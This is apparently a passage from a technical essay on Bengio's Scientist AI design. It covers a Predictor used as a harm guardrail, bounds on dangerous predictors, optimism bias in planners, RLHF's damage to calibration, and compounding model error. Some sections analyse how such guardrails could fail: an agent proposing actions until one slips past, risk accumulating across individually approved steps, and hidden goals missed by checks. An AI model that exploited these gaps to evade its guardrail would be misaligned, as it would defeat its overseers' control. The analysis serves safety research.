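The Predictor can also serve as a guardrail, a check that blocks harmful outputs. People first describe a harmful event H. The Scaffold then asks for the probability of H if it releases an answer and if it withholds the answer, and compares the two in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)):

Δ = log-odds of H if released − log-odds of H if withheld

It withholds the answer if Δ reaches a threshold α. The evaluator in this design consists of H and α, and people can change either without retraining the Predictor.

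In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a probability of 0.55 that it would, and a probability of 0.3 that releasing this answer leads to harm. If the probability of harm without the answer were 0.01, releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm from −4.60 to −0.85. This increase of 3.75 is well above a threshold of 0.5, so the Scaffold would give no prediction.

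The same check works on an agent that nobody fully trusts. The agent proposes to run some code, the Predictor estimates the harm, and the Scaffold allows or blocks the code. Blocking an action is safe only when doing nothing is safe, so a guardrail in a moving car would need a cautious default action such as slowing down.

Approving each action separately can also let risk build up. Suppose α is 0.1 and the agent takes 50 actions that each add 0.09 to the log-odds. If the effects add, the total rise is 4.5, which turns a risk of 1 in 10,000 into nearly 1 in 100. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the whole deployment a fixed risk budget and dividing it among the actions, but they leave the details to later work.

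### How rare dangerous predictors must be

The guardrail fails if training produces a network that underestimates harm in just the cases where a disaster depends on it. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its own guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. The exact posterior, not the network, supplies the probabilities for this comparison. They group predictors with about the same training loss into bands and prove that at every step of training

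P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's weights are still random. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most 1 in 10,000.

The proof takes a few lines and assumes little beyond the existence of a finite C. The bound is reassuring only if C and R are small, and nobody can compute either of them directly. The wider safety case therefore needs these assumptions:

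1. Causing H takes many coordinated errors, or very large ones, so few of the predictors with a given loss could do it.
2. Training contains no signal about consequences, and the signals it does contain don't happen to single out dangerous predictors.
3. The exact posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail over the whole deployment.
4. Nobody has chosen the prior or the data so as to steer the posterior toward harm.

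For the first assumption, Bengio and colleagues describe a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users. If the errors were independent and each had a probability of 0.01, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a network's errors often share a cause. If the Predictor has learned that flattery is harmless, it may misjudge all 10,000 replies for that one reason, so the relevant probability is that of learning one wrong thing. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem in an appendix, noting that dangerous predictors need not be rare if the harmful errors lie along directions in which the network can vary a lot without changing its loss.

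In his talk, Bengio compared dangerous predictors to winning strategies in Go. If one move in 100 is good, the chance of playing 100 good moves at random is 10⁻²⁰⁰. Yet AlphaZero began with random play and became superhuman, because its training rewarded winning. The initial rarity of dangerous predictors offers protection only if training doesn't push toward them, so the argument depends heavily on consequence invariance.

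Researchers could refute the claim about R by searching for dangerous predictors among those with nearly the same loss. Finding many would show that R is not small, though finding none would prove little. Readers who doubt the claim about C can rely on a simpler result, which is that with enough computation the Predictor approaches the posterior and its guardrail becomes as safe as the posterior's. Since all training stops before the Predictor reaches that limit, this result doesn't cover networks trained in practice.

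### Proofs about a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a different kind of assurance in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their design has a world model, a safety specification giving the property the AI system must have, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee that the system has this property in the world model. The world model can leave out anything irrelevant to the specification. Where it is uncertain, it should if possible include more outcomes than will actually occur.

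Suppose the specification for a warehouse robot is that it must never be moving when it touches a person. The robot travels at up to 1 metre per second and needs half a second to stop. In the world model, people can walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. The robot and a person can therefore come at most 1.5 metres closer while the robot brakes, so a verifier can prove that the robot meets the specification if it brakes whenever someone is within 2 metres. A person running at 5 metres per second could still collide with the robot before it stops. The proof would still be valid, but the world model's limit on how fast people move would be wrong.

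*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal and notes that they "remain challenging to construct". In *AI and World Models*, a draft from January, Worden (2026) adds that a guardrail's world model has to cover people's social lives as well as their physical surroundings, because an AI system's actions affect both equally. He also argues that only symbolic programs or ordinary software can support formal guarantees, because nobody can derive general properties of a large neural network from its billions of weights. If he is right about both, someone would have to describe how bank customers react to rumours in a form that a verifier can use. Guarantees seem much more achievable for machines in narrow, well-understood settings than for a general assistant.

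Scientist AI does without this kind of proof so that it can handle a wider range of questions. Its Predictor can take a question about customers or rumours as easily as one about braking distances, but its answers are estimates from a neural network.

### Whether goals come back

Critics object that a powerful predictor will form hypotheses about itself, and that any lasting error in its model of the world can have the same effect as a goal. Suppose the Predictor's model wrongly treats inspections at a chemical plant as a cause of accidents. If it were used as a guardrail, it would block every inspection, as would a system whose goal was to avoid being inspected.

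A mistaken Predictor and a system with a goal would respond differently to opposition. Bengio defines agency as bringing about outcomes robustly, despite chance and opposition. If the plant's managers inspect without asking, the mistaken Predictor does nothing more, while a system with a goal would look for another way to stop them. This makes a fixed error less dangerous than a goal, though the error can still do harm for as long as people rely on it.

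Bengio and colleagues reply that if a network had a hidden goal of its own, the goal would either show up in the Explainer's statements or require a coordinated pattern of errors, which their bound is meant to cover. They admit that checking the statements could miss beliefs the network can't put into words, and that the problem of extracting all of a model's knowledge is still unsolved.

Agency can also return through the way people use the answers. A program that only grades chess moves becomes a player if someone always plays its highest-graded move, even though the program itself has not changed. Defenders of the design reply that the grades are the same however people use them, whereas a capable agent would choose different outputs if it expected people to resist. This is a good defence of the Predictor, but it does not show that a system acting on the Predictor's answers is safe. Bengio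 and colleagues accept that a Scaffold can turn the whole system into an agent, and they leave the safety of such agents to future work. People can read a planner's written goals and still not know which plans it will find.

They also warn that training the Predictor on the results of its own actions would bring back the pressure that the design removes. Giving up this kind of training would be a major sacrifice, since Dreamer and MuZero both became skilled through it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that making a system honest requires changing only the training objective and how the data is processed. But the design doesn't start from an existing language model, so a developer would have to convert the data and train a large network from scratch. Some critics doubt that the resulting system could match the leading ones in time to matter.

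### Harms missing from the data

The safety bound doesn't cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes. It measures danger by the posterior's probabilities, which reflect only what the data can support. If nothing in the data suggests that a new compound is explosive, even a perfect Predictor will rate it as safe.

The posterior does better when the data don't settle a question. Suppose one theory predicts that the compound is harmless and another, with a weight of 0.02, predicts that it will explode. A system that keeps only its best theory assigns no risk to an explosion, while the posterior assigns 0.02, which may be enough for the guardrail to stop the experiment. This advantage comes from averaging over many models of the world and doesn't depend on any claim about goals.

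Accuracy on most questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on questions about catastrophic actions. Bengio and colleagues show that if the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions it receives, the share of questions on which it is confident but the posterior isn't will approach zero. Suppose that share has fallen to 1 in 10,000, and 1 question in 100,000 concerns a catastrophic action. The Predictor could then be confidently wrong on every question about a catastrophic action without exceeding that share.

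Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to give questions about harm a minimum weight. They also recommend cautious thresholds and withholding an answer when uncertainty is large. These measures help most with harms that resemble past ones. The Predictor has no direct examples of a catastrophe that has never happened, so it must reason from what it has learned about causes. An agent that keeps proposing new actions until one passes the guardrail will find the gaps in that knowledge more often than it would by chance.

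## Whether mixing preferences with predictions distorts the predictions

Scientist AI keeps goals out of the Predictor so that only evidence can change its answers. Other designs put actions, outcomes and success into one probabilistic model. Such a model can hold correct probabilities for all three. Problems arise when an agent uses it to look for a good result, because a good result can come from a good action or from good luck, and the agent controls only the action.

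### Searching for the best trajectory

*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang et al., 2022) shows the problem with a choice between two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of +10 or −10 with equal probability, and action 2 gives +6 or +4 with equal probability.

Action 1: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0

Action 2: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5

Action 2 is better both on average and in the worst case. Suppose a network learns from recordings of an agent that chose between the actions at random. The recordings contain four equally common sequences, and the network correctly gives each a probability of 0.25.

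Trajectory Transformer (2021) trains a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to continue recordings of states, actions and rewards. To plan, it generates possible continuations and keeps those with the highest estimated return. The best of the four sequences is action 1 followed by +10, so the agent takes action 1. The search selects the outcome along with the action, as if the agent could choose both.

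Decision Transformer, from the same year, doesn't search. It takes a target return as an input and outputs the action most likely to lead to that return. Its developers set the target to the highest return in the data, which here is 10. Action 2 never brought 10, so Bayes' rule gives

P(action 1 | return = 10) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0) = 1

A target of 6 would lead the agent to choose action 2, but someone would have to know in advance that 6 was the right target. The agent becomes reckless if the target is too high and misses good opportunities if it is too low.

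Villaflor and colleagues call this fault optimism bias. It comes from how both methods use the recordings, which correctly show +10 following action 1 half the time.

### Conditioning on success

Control as inference, the method that adds an "optimality" variable to the predictive model, has the same fault in its basic form. It weights every outcome by e to the power of its reward. An action's score is the logarithm of its average weight:

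Action 1: ln(0.5 e¹⁰ + 0.5 e⁻¹⁰) ≈ 9.3

Action 2: ln(0.5 e⁶ + 0.5 e⁴) ≈ 5.4

Subtracting 10 from every reward would turn the weights into proper probabilities without changing the choice. The agent picks each action with probability proportional to e raised to the action's score, so it takes action 1 about 98% of the time. The preference also distorts the agent's forecast. Once the agent assumes success, the probability of −10 after action 1 drops from 0.5 to about two in a billion.

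Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains that such an agent behaves as if it could influence the world's dynamics, with a penalty equal to the divergence between the dynamics it assumes and the true ones. Assuming that action 1 always brings +10 raises the expected reward from 0 to 10 and incurs a penalty of ln 2, or about 0.7, which gives the score of 9.3.

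Scaling the rewards down weakens the effect, but it also weakens the preferences. If the designer divides every reward by 10, the scores become 0.43 and 0.50. Action 2 now scores higher, but the agent chooses it only 52% of the time.

Levine's remedy is to hold the dynamics fixed and infer only the actions. An action's score is then its reward plus the average value of what follows, which again gives scores of 0 and 5. The agent takes action 2 with probability e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁰), or about 0.993, and larger rewards bring its behaviour closer to ordinary reward maximisation.

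The remedy is still a form of approximate inference, so the designer can describe everything in terms of probability. But in practice it separates prediction from preference again, because the rewards affect which action the agent chooses and no longer affect what it expects to happen afterwards. Typical active inference programs already work this way, since they compute expected free energy from untilted predictions.

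### Driving among cars that may not cooperate

Villaflor and colleagues built a planner called SPLT Transformer, which has separate networks for the driver's behaviour and the world's response. Each network takes a short code with at most 16 possible values. One driver code might stand for following closely and another for keeping a distance. One world code might stand for the car ahead braking and another for it speeding up. The program makes a rollout for every pair of codes, at most 256 in all, and calls the predicted return for driver code i and world code j R_ij. It then selects the driver code with the best worst case:

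choose i to maximise min_j R_ij

In the example with two actions, the worst cases are −10 and 4, so this rule picks action 2.

The world model in SPLT predicts rewards and returns along with the next state, so the evaluator is part of that model. SPLT does separate the agent's choice from the world's response, and this is enough to remove the optimism bias. A drawback of the worst-case rule is that the agent would turn down an action that yields 100 in 99% of cases and 3 in the rest, and take a certain 4 instead.

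The researchers first tested the planner on a simple problem in which one car follows another. Half the time the leading car brakes hard at the last possible moment, and half the time it speeds away, with no sign beforehand of which it will do. They then used CARLA, a driving simulator. In its NoCrash test, the agents learned from drives in one town and drove through dense traffic in another. The Leaderboard test adds lane changes and highways.

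| Method | Following a car: return | Following a car: success | NoCrash: success | Leaderboard: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPLT Transformer | 78.5 | 100% | 96.3% | 68.5 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 58.8 | 100% | 89.0% | 55.7 |
| Decision Transformer, highest target | 28.5 | 50% | 92.0% | 63.4 |
| Decision Transformer, target tuned by hand | 73.4 | 100% | 96.0% | 70.4 |
| Imitation of the recorded drivers | 58.0 | 100% | 95.3% | 51.7 |
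| Implicit Q-Learning | not tested | not tested | 99.0% | 66.5 |

With the highest target, Decision Transformer crashed every time the leading car braked. Trajectory Transformer avoided crashes with its default settings but drove hardly better than imitation. With a more aggressive search, its return rose to 67.3, but it succeeded in only 92% of trials.

The evidence for separate models is weaker in the two CARLA tests. A hand-tuned Decision Transformer did about as well as SPLT, although Villaflor and colleagues found its best target arbitrary and hard to guess without test drives. Implicit Q-Learning did best on NoCrash without any world model, by learning cautious value estimates. With only three training runs per method, differences of a few points on the Leaderboard mean little. The results do show that searching a joint model for the best trajectory works poorly in traffic, but using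 separate models is only one way to avoid that search.

### When each action has one outcome

Luck and choice can't be confused if each action has only one possible outcome. Levine points out that conditioning on success then leaves the dynamics unchanged, because only one transition was possible. The agent can bring about the sequence with the highest reward.

Joint models have done well under such conditions. Janner (2023) reports in *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control* that Trajectory Transformer matched or beat the best earlier methods at learning to control simulated walking and running figures from recorded data. It did so without many of the components that reinforcement learning usually needs. On a maze task with rare rewards, it beat Decision Transformer and Implicit Q-Learning when a separately learned value function guided its search. A joint model of trajectories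 can therefore still benefit from a separate evaluator.

A little randomness may do no harm either. Suppose action 1 brings +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise. Its expected return is above 5 whenever p is above 0.75, so the optimistic search then picks the right action, though for the wrong reason. But if a failure brings −1,000 instead of −10, p has to exceed 0.995. An optimistic planner is therefore much safer for controlling a simulated runner, where a fall does little harm, than for driving a car.

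### Mistaking one's own action for evidence

A joint model can also mislead an agent when nobody conditions on success. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens it. A network learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

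The network works perfectly as a forecaster of the expert. If the expert opens box 1, the network predicts a prize with certainty and is right. But when the network has to play, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks either box with probability 0.5. It then predicts with certainty that the box it picked contains the prize, although the true probability is 0.5. It treats its own random choice as if it were the expert's informed one. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

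Their remedy is to treat the agent's own actions as interventions, do(a), as Scientist AI does with published forecasts. If θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o the observation that follows, the two ways of updating beliefs are

Action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Action as intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The intervention leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would take this action if θ were true. The agent then learns from the results of its action but not from having taken it.

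The difference grows over repeated choices. In another of their examples, an agent imitates an expert who plays five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose the agent tries machine 3 and loses. If it counts its own action as evidence, the probability that machine 3 is the best rises from 0.2 to 0.33, because the choice favours machine 3 over any other machine by six to one and the loss counts against it by only three to one. If the agent treats its action as an intervention, the probability falls to 0.08.

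Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each kind of agent. Two of the three deluded agents settled on a wrong machine, and one of them played it 19 times. The three agents that treated their actions as interventions tried more machines at first and ended up mostly playing the best one.

The argument also applies to the target return in Decision Transformer. The user chooses the target, but the model conditions on it as if it were an observed outcome. Given a target of 10, the model therefore infers that action 1 will turn out well.

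A separate world model doesn't solve this problem by itself. If it learned from the same recordings of the expert, it would predict a prize in whichever box the agent opens. It would need to learn from choices made without the expert's knowledge, such as the agent's own guesses, which find the prize half the time. Glass boxes would also help, since delusions don't arise when the agent can observe what the expert knew.

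Ortega and colleagues propose a way to train the agent if the expert is available. After the agent acts, the expert reveals what they would have done in the same situation. The agent's loss depends on the probability it gave to the expert's action, not on the action it took. Recordings alone can't provide this correction, because they don't show how the expert would have continued after the agent acted differently. In 2021 the researchers considered learning from recordings alone an open problem.

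They suggest that the same delusion can occur in language models, because a model predicts each sentence from text that includes its own earlier sentences. In an imagined conversation, a fast-food program announces cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that the menu has tacos, and then announces cheeseburgers again.

### What preference training does to a language model

Developers first train a language model to predict text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model on people's choices between answers, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. This adds preferences to a network that already predicts text.

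Researchers often measure the effect by calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it assigns a probability of 0.7 are right 70% of the time. In *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI (2023) tested GPT-4 on part of a standard set of multiple-choice questions before and after this kind of training. The original model was "highly calibrated", and the training made its calibration significantly worse. However, the two versions did equally well on average across a range of exams, so the training seems to have harmed the model's confidence estimates more than its knowledge.

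The mathematics of RLHF helps to explain this. The usual objective is the average reward minus β times the divergence from the original model. The distribution that maximises it gives each answer y the probability

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) × exp( r(y) / β )

This applies the weighting from control as inference to answers. Suppose a calibrated model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reward model scores the likelier answer one point higher. With β = 0.25, the probability of that answer rises from 0.6 to 0.99, but the answer is still right only 60% of the time.

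The new distribution is a better policy, because always giving the likelier answer is right 60% of the time, whereas choosing between the answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 is right only 52% of the time. But 0.99 is badly wrong as a forecast, because it now describes how often the model gives the likelier answer, not the chance that the answer is correct.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer a theory of why the original models are calibrated. Suppose that a model is 70% confident in one of two answers but right only 60% of the time. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce its average prediction loss from 0.70 to 0.67. Training on prediction should make such easy improvements, but there is no reason to expect training on reward to do so. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such improvement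 remains, but their claim that ordinary training makes these improvements is partly conjecture.

They tested the theory in more than 650 evaluations of models from four families. For each question, they sampled 50 answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Nearly all the original models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but many of the versions with further training were overconfident.

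The researchers compared three versions of the same model: the original, one trained to imitate good answers, and one also trained with direct preference optimisation, which learns from preferences without a separate reward model. The preference-trained version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Learning to answer questions in conversation therefore seems less harmful to calibration than learning from preferences. Preferences aren't the only cause of miscalibration, though. Original models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step on mathematics problems. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up only a modest share of the 50 answers.

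### Predicting text and producing it

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Predicting vs. Acting* that the loss goes beyond calibration. They compared RLHF versions of Llama 2 and OLMo models with the originals on nine collections of text. The RLHF versions were consistently worse at predicting the next word, even on conversations with chat assistants. They remained worse after further training on the same kind of text used in the test.

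The RLHF models were much better at predicting their own writing. On text they had generated themselves, they gave the likeliest next token (a word or part of one) an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the original models. Their answers to the same prompt also shared a lot of wording. When the researchers drew 100 answers to each of 80 prompts, the most common run of ten tokens appeared in an average of 60 of the 100 answers.

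Li and colleagues think such repetition serves a purpose. To write a long, coherent answer, a model must be able to predict roughly what it will write later, which is easier when it has fewer options. A model that predicts other people's documents has to give probability to every likely continuation. They argue that a model with a fixed number of weights must trade off some of one ability for the other. They suggest a system that uses one model to act and consults another for predictions.

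Their experiments show that RLHF as developers then practised it made prediction worse, but they don't show that every method must. The researchers tested few models and didn't repeat the training runs. They also couldn't recover the lost ability, but that doesn't prove that the information has gone from the network, and they claim only that the ability isn't trivial to recover.

### Evidence from 2026 and possible repairs

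Recent measurements still show the loss of calibration. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that the original models made only 38 to 104 high-confidence errors on 22,267 factual questions. After further training, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.017 to 0.264 in Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 0.018 to 0.262 in Llama-3.1-8B. The trained models often gave invented answers a probability of 0.95 or more.

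The rewards themselves may cause part of the distortion. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that reward models often favour confident answers whether or not they are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which makes guessing the better strategy. If so, better rewards could correct some of the distortion without a separate model of preferences.

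The same paper describes a result by Sanz-Guerrero and others that resembles a self-delusion. Models trained to follow instructions were significantly more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own output than when the user supplied it. By Ortega's argument, the opposite should happen, because a model's own answer gives it no new information. But the two effects may have different causes.

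Reinforcement learning can also improve predictions if it rewards their accuracy. *CALIBER* (2026) rewards a model for correct answers and for accurate confidence both before and after it reasons about a problem. Among the methods tested on a model with 7 billion parameters, it gave the best balance between correct answers and accurate confidence. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model as a world model for agents. On command-line tasks, the model's accuracy in predicting the computer's response rose from 69.9% to 78.3%, and it also became better at carrying out tasks. These results count against the idea that a single network must lose predictive ability as it learns to act. They also suggest that the network needs a training signal for prediction as well as one for success.

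Other researchers use the original model, from before preference training, to correct the preference-trained one. *BaseCal* (2026) uses it to reassess the preference-trained model's answers, or to train a small correction based on that model's internal states. *SupportCal* (2026) uses original models to fit a single number that rescales the preference-trained model's confidence. Neither method needs questions with known answers, because the correction comes from a model that preference training never changed.

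## How prediction errors grow along a plan

A world model makes mistakes even when its probabilities contain no preferences, and each prediction in a rollout builds on the one before. If a model predicts the next state correctly 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets every step right in 90% of 10-step rollouts but only 37% of 100-step rollouts.

Whether an early mistake grows along a rollout depends on the task. Some mistakes disappear. For example, if a model puts a marble on the wrong side of a bowl, it will still predict that the marble ends up at the bottom a few seconds later. Other mistakes make the next prediction worse, because the model has to predict from a state it never saw in training. Researchers call this growth "compounding error".

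### Starting from states that never occurred

*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) uses a simple video game to show the problem. The player steers a spaceship along the bottom of the screen and fires at three targets. Each shot loses 1 point, a hit earns 10, and a hit in line with the target's bullseye earns another 10. The bullseyes move back and forth. The model receives only the current image, which doesn't show which way a bullseye is moving when it is in the centre of its target. The model can predict everything else perfectly.

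Although the player can score without aiming at bullseyes, the model with the lowest possible one-step error was essentially useless for planning. Its mistakes about the bullseyes produced images that never occur in the real game. Its predictions from those images were even worse, and within a few steps the targets themselves vanished from its predictions. Another model of the same type would get the same score on a test of one-step accuracy, because it made the same errors on real images, but its rollouts stayed usable because it gave sensible predictions from its own faulty images.

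A plan can also take the agent itself into unfamiliar states. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a helicopter whose model learned from flights close to an expert's path. The controller planned with this model flies differently from the expert, so the helicopter soon reaches regions where the model is poor. For a model trained on a fixed batch of data, their performance guarantee includes a factor for how much more often a situation occurs under the new policy than in the data, and this factor can be arbitrarily large.

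Ross and Bagnell's remedy is to keep collecting data. Half of each new batch comes from flying the current policy and half from a source of exploration, such as the expert's flights. The program then retrains the model on all the data collected so far and plans again. The guarantee no longer depends on how far the learned policy strays from the original data. The drawback is that somebody has to fly policies based on a model that is still poor. This is easier to accept in a simulator, where they ran their tests.

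### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, which supplied the case for likelihood training, gives a worst case for how far such errors can distort the value of a policy. Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the agent knows the rewards. With an effective horizon of H = 1/(1−γ), no value can exceed H. In every state, the model puts at most a share ε of the probability on the wrong next states. The usual derivation has three steps:

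1. At the next step, a share ε of the probability goes to the wrong states. At worst, the model replaces states worth H with states worth 0, which costs γεH.
2. The model's values for the next states may also be wrong. If Δ is the largest error in any state, this adds at most γΔ.
3. Therefore Δ ≤ γεH + γΔ, which gives Δ ≤ γεH².

The horizon appears squared because a longer plan has more steps at which the model can make a mistake, and each mistake affects more of the steps that follow. With ε = 0.01 and an effective horizon of 11, the bound is 1.1. With a horizon of 101, it is 101, which is the highest value possible, so the bound is uninformative.

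Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that this derivation counts too much. It adds a fresh error at every step, even for rollouts that have already gone wrong, until the errors add up to more than the whole probability. They track the share of probability on which the model and the world still agree. After t steps this share is at least (1−ε)ᵗ, the same calculation that gave 37% for 100 steps. Only the rest can bring wrong rewards, so the error is at most

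Σ γᵗ (1 − (1−ε)ᵗ) = 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1−ε))

With ε = 0.01, this comes to 11 − 10 = 1 at a horizon of 11, and 101 − 50.5 = 50.5 at a horizon of 101. The error as a share of the highest possible value is (H−1)ε / (1 + (H−1)ε), so it reaches one half when the horizon is about 1/ε steps.

Lobel and Parr use a two-state example to prove that no smaller bound holds in general. Suppose a pump earns 1 a day and never fails, but the model gives it a 1% chance each day of failing for good. At a horizon of 101 days, the pump is worth 101, but the model's estimate is 50.5. If the real pump had that risk and it was left out of the model, the estimate would be too high by the same amount.

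Errors about rewards grow more slowly. If the model predicts every state correctly but the evaluator misjudges each step's reward by 0.01, the total is wrong by at most 1.01 at a horizon of 101. A wrong reward affects one step, while a wrong state can affect every step after it. (An evaluator that is badly wrong about a whole class of states can of course do far more damage.)

A planner that chooses the best policy according to the model loses at most twice the value error compared with the truly best policy. This limit is 2 out of 11 at the shorter horizon and the entire value at the longer one. The loss is smaller in most tasks, because a wrong state usually still has some value and many mistakes correct themselves.

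### Planning less far ahead

If errors grow with the horizon, a planner with a poor model may do better by looking less far ahead. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, therefore use two discount factors. One defines how much later rewards count when the researchers judge the result, and it stays fixed. The planner uses the other, which can be smaller. For rewards between 0 and 1, their bound on the loss from planning with an estimated model amounts to

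loss ≤ (H_judged − H_plan) + 2 × H_plan² × e

Here e is a sampling error that shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. A longer planning horizon reduces the first part of the bound and increases the second. If e is 0.05, the bound is lowest at a planning horizon of 5 steps. With 25 times as much data, e falls to 0.01 and the best horizon rises to 25 steps. (This ignores a slow increase of e with the horizon.) The bound is useful only for showing that more data favors a longer horizon, because if plans are judged over 100 steps, it still allows losses of 97.5 and 87.5 respectively.

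The second part reflects overfitting, or mistaking chance patterns in the data for real ones. At a discount factor of 0, the best policy is to take the highest immediate reward, whatever the model predicts. As the factor approaches 1, almost every policy is best in some possible world, so a few unrepresentative observations can lead the planner to a bad one.

Jiang and colleagues tested this in 1,000 randomly generated worlds, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action could lead to five of the states, with random probabilities. For every world, they generated 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 sequences of ten random actions. They built a model from each dataset, planned with different discount factors, and evaluated every policy in the true world with a discount factor of 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 steps. The best discount factor for planning rose with the amount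 of data, but on average it stayed below about 0.65, a horizon of under three steps, at all four sizes.

Such a short horizon suits these worlds because each action scatters the agent at random, so an early choice soon stops mattering. In a maze with its only reward 15 steps away, a factor of 0.65 per step would shrink a reward of 1 to 0.0016, and small errors elsewhere in the model could easily outweigh it. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari found that when the model is accurate, features of the reward function and of the transitions limit the loss from planning with a short horizon.

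An incomplete search has much the same effect as a poor model. In another test, Jiang and colleagues gave a tree-search planner an accurate simulator but limited the number of simulated runs. An intermediate search depth always produced the most reward, and the best depth increased as they raised the number of runs from 5,000 to 100,000.

A designer can choose the planning factor by cross-validation, planning with a model built from part of the data and scoring the resulting policy in a model built from the rest. In tests, this came close to the best fixed factor at every amount of data, although the score is biased when there is little data. The horizon can also vary from state to state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that learns how much error its model accumulates around each state and uses a shorter horizon where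 the error is large. The agent learned policies considerably more efficiently than the methods it was compared with.

The discount factor here compensates for a weak world model, though it can be mistaken for a statement about preferences. If a program stores only the value 0.65, nobody can later tell whether it was chosen because the owner was impatient or because the designer had too little data. If the program stores separate discount factors for the owner's preferences and for planning, the designer can raise the planning factor as the model improves without changing the owner's.

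### Short rollouts from real states

An agent can also learn a long task without long rollouts. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, start each rollout from a state recorded in the real environment and follow the current policy for only k predicted steps. They call this a branched rollout, and Sutton's Dyna is the case with k = 1. The agent can then practise the end of a long task without predicting everything that leads up to it.

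Taken literally, Janner and colleagues' first bound on the error implies that k = 0 is best, which means not using the model at all. The bound assumes that the model's error grows quickly as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. When they measured the error, it did grow, but more slowly when the model had learned from more data.

With the measured error in the bound, the choice of k comes down to a simple rule. Let ε_m be the share of probability that the model misplaces per step under the current policy, and ε_π the largest shift in the policy's action probabilities since the data were collected. After k steps, another predicted step improves the bound as long as

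ε_m < γᵏ ε_π

The alternative to using the model is using old data, which was collected under a different policy. The model is worth using if its error is smaller than the difference between that policy and the current one. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a policy difference of 0.1, the rule gives 11 model steps for a model error of 0.09, 69 steps for an error of 0.05, and none for any error above 0.1.

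The agent needed less real data than earlier model-based methods and eventually performed as well as the best agents without a model. It also worked on long tasks where other model-based methods failed entirely. Short rollouts explain only part of these results, because the agent's world model consisted of several networks and the program picked one at random for each prediction.

### What the other remedies cost

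Another remedy is to plan again after every step. The agent carries out the first action, observes where it is, and starts a new rollout from there, so earlier prediction errors don't carry over. But it still has to look far ahead to choose that first action. If a hiker takes a branch of a gorge that ends at a cliff 50 steps later, replanning doesn't help until the cliff comes within range of the predictions. Replanning also takes more computation, since a task of 100 steps needs 100 searches instead of one.

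Talvitie's remedy is to train the model on its own output. The model and the game run side by side, and when the model produces a faulty image, it learns to predict the real next image from the faulty one. Talvitie proves that the error measured this way is more closely tied to the error in value than ordinary one-step error is, provided that the world is deterministic and the actions in rollouts don't depend on the state.

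This training signal is misleading when the environment is random. Suppose a coin lands heads in the world and tails in the rollout, and is not flipped again. From tails, a perfect model predicts tails, but training counts this as an error because the real coin shows heads. Any method that compares sampled rollouts with real sequences has this problem. Talvitie's algorithm also learns a separate model for each step of the rollout, which requires more training.

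The agent can also stop the rollout after k steps and let a value function V estimate the rest:

estimate = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₖ)

Dreamer uses its critic this way. For the pump that never fails, the true value is 101, but a model that predicts a 1% daily risk of failure gives an estimate of 50.5. The table shows the estimates when the value function replaces the model's predictions at different points in the plan. The three versions of the value function assign a working pump values of 101, 90 and 40, and all three assign a broken pump a value of 0.

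| Predicted steps | V = 101 | V = 90 | V = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 90 | 40 |
| 5 | 96.2 | 86.2 | 41.0 |
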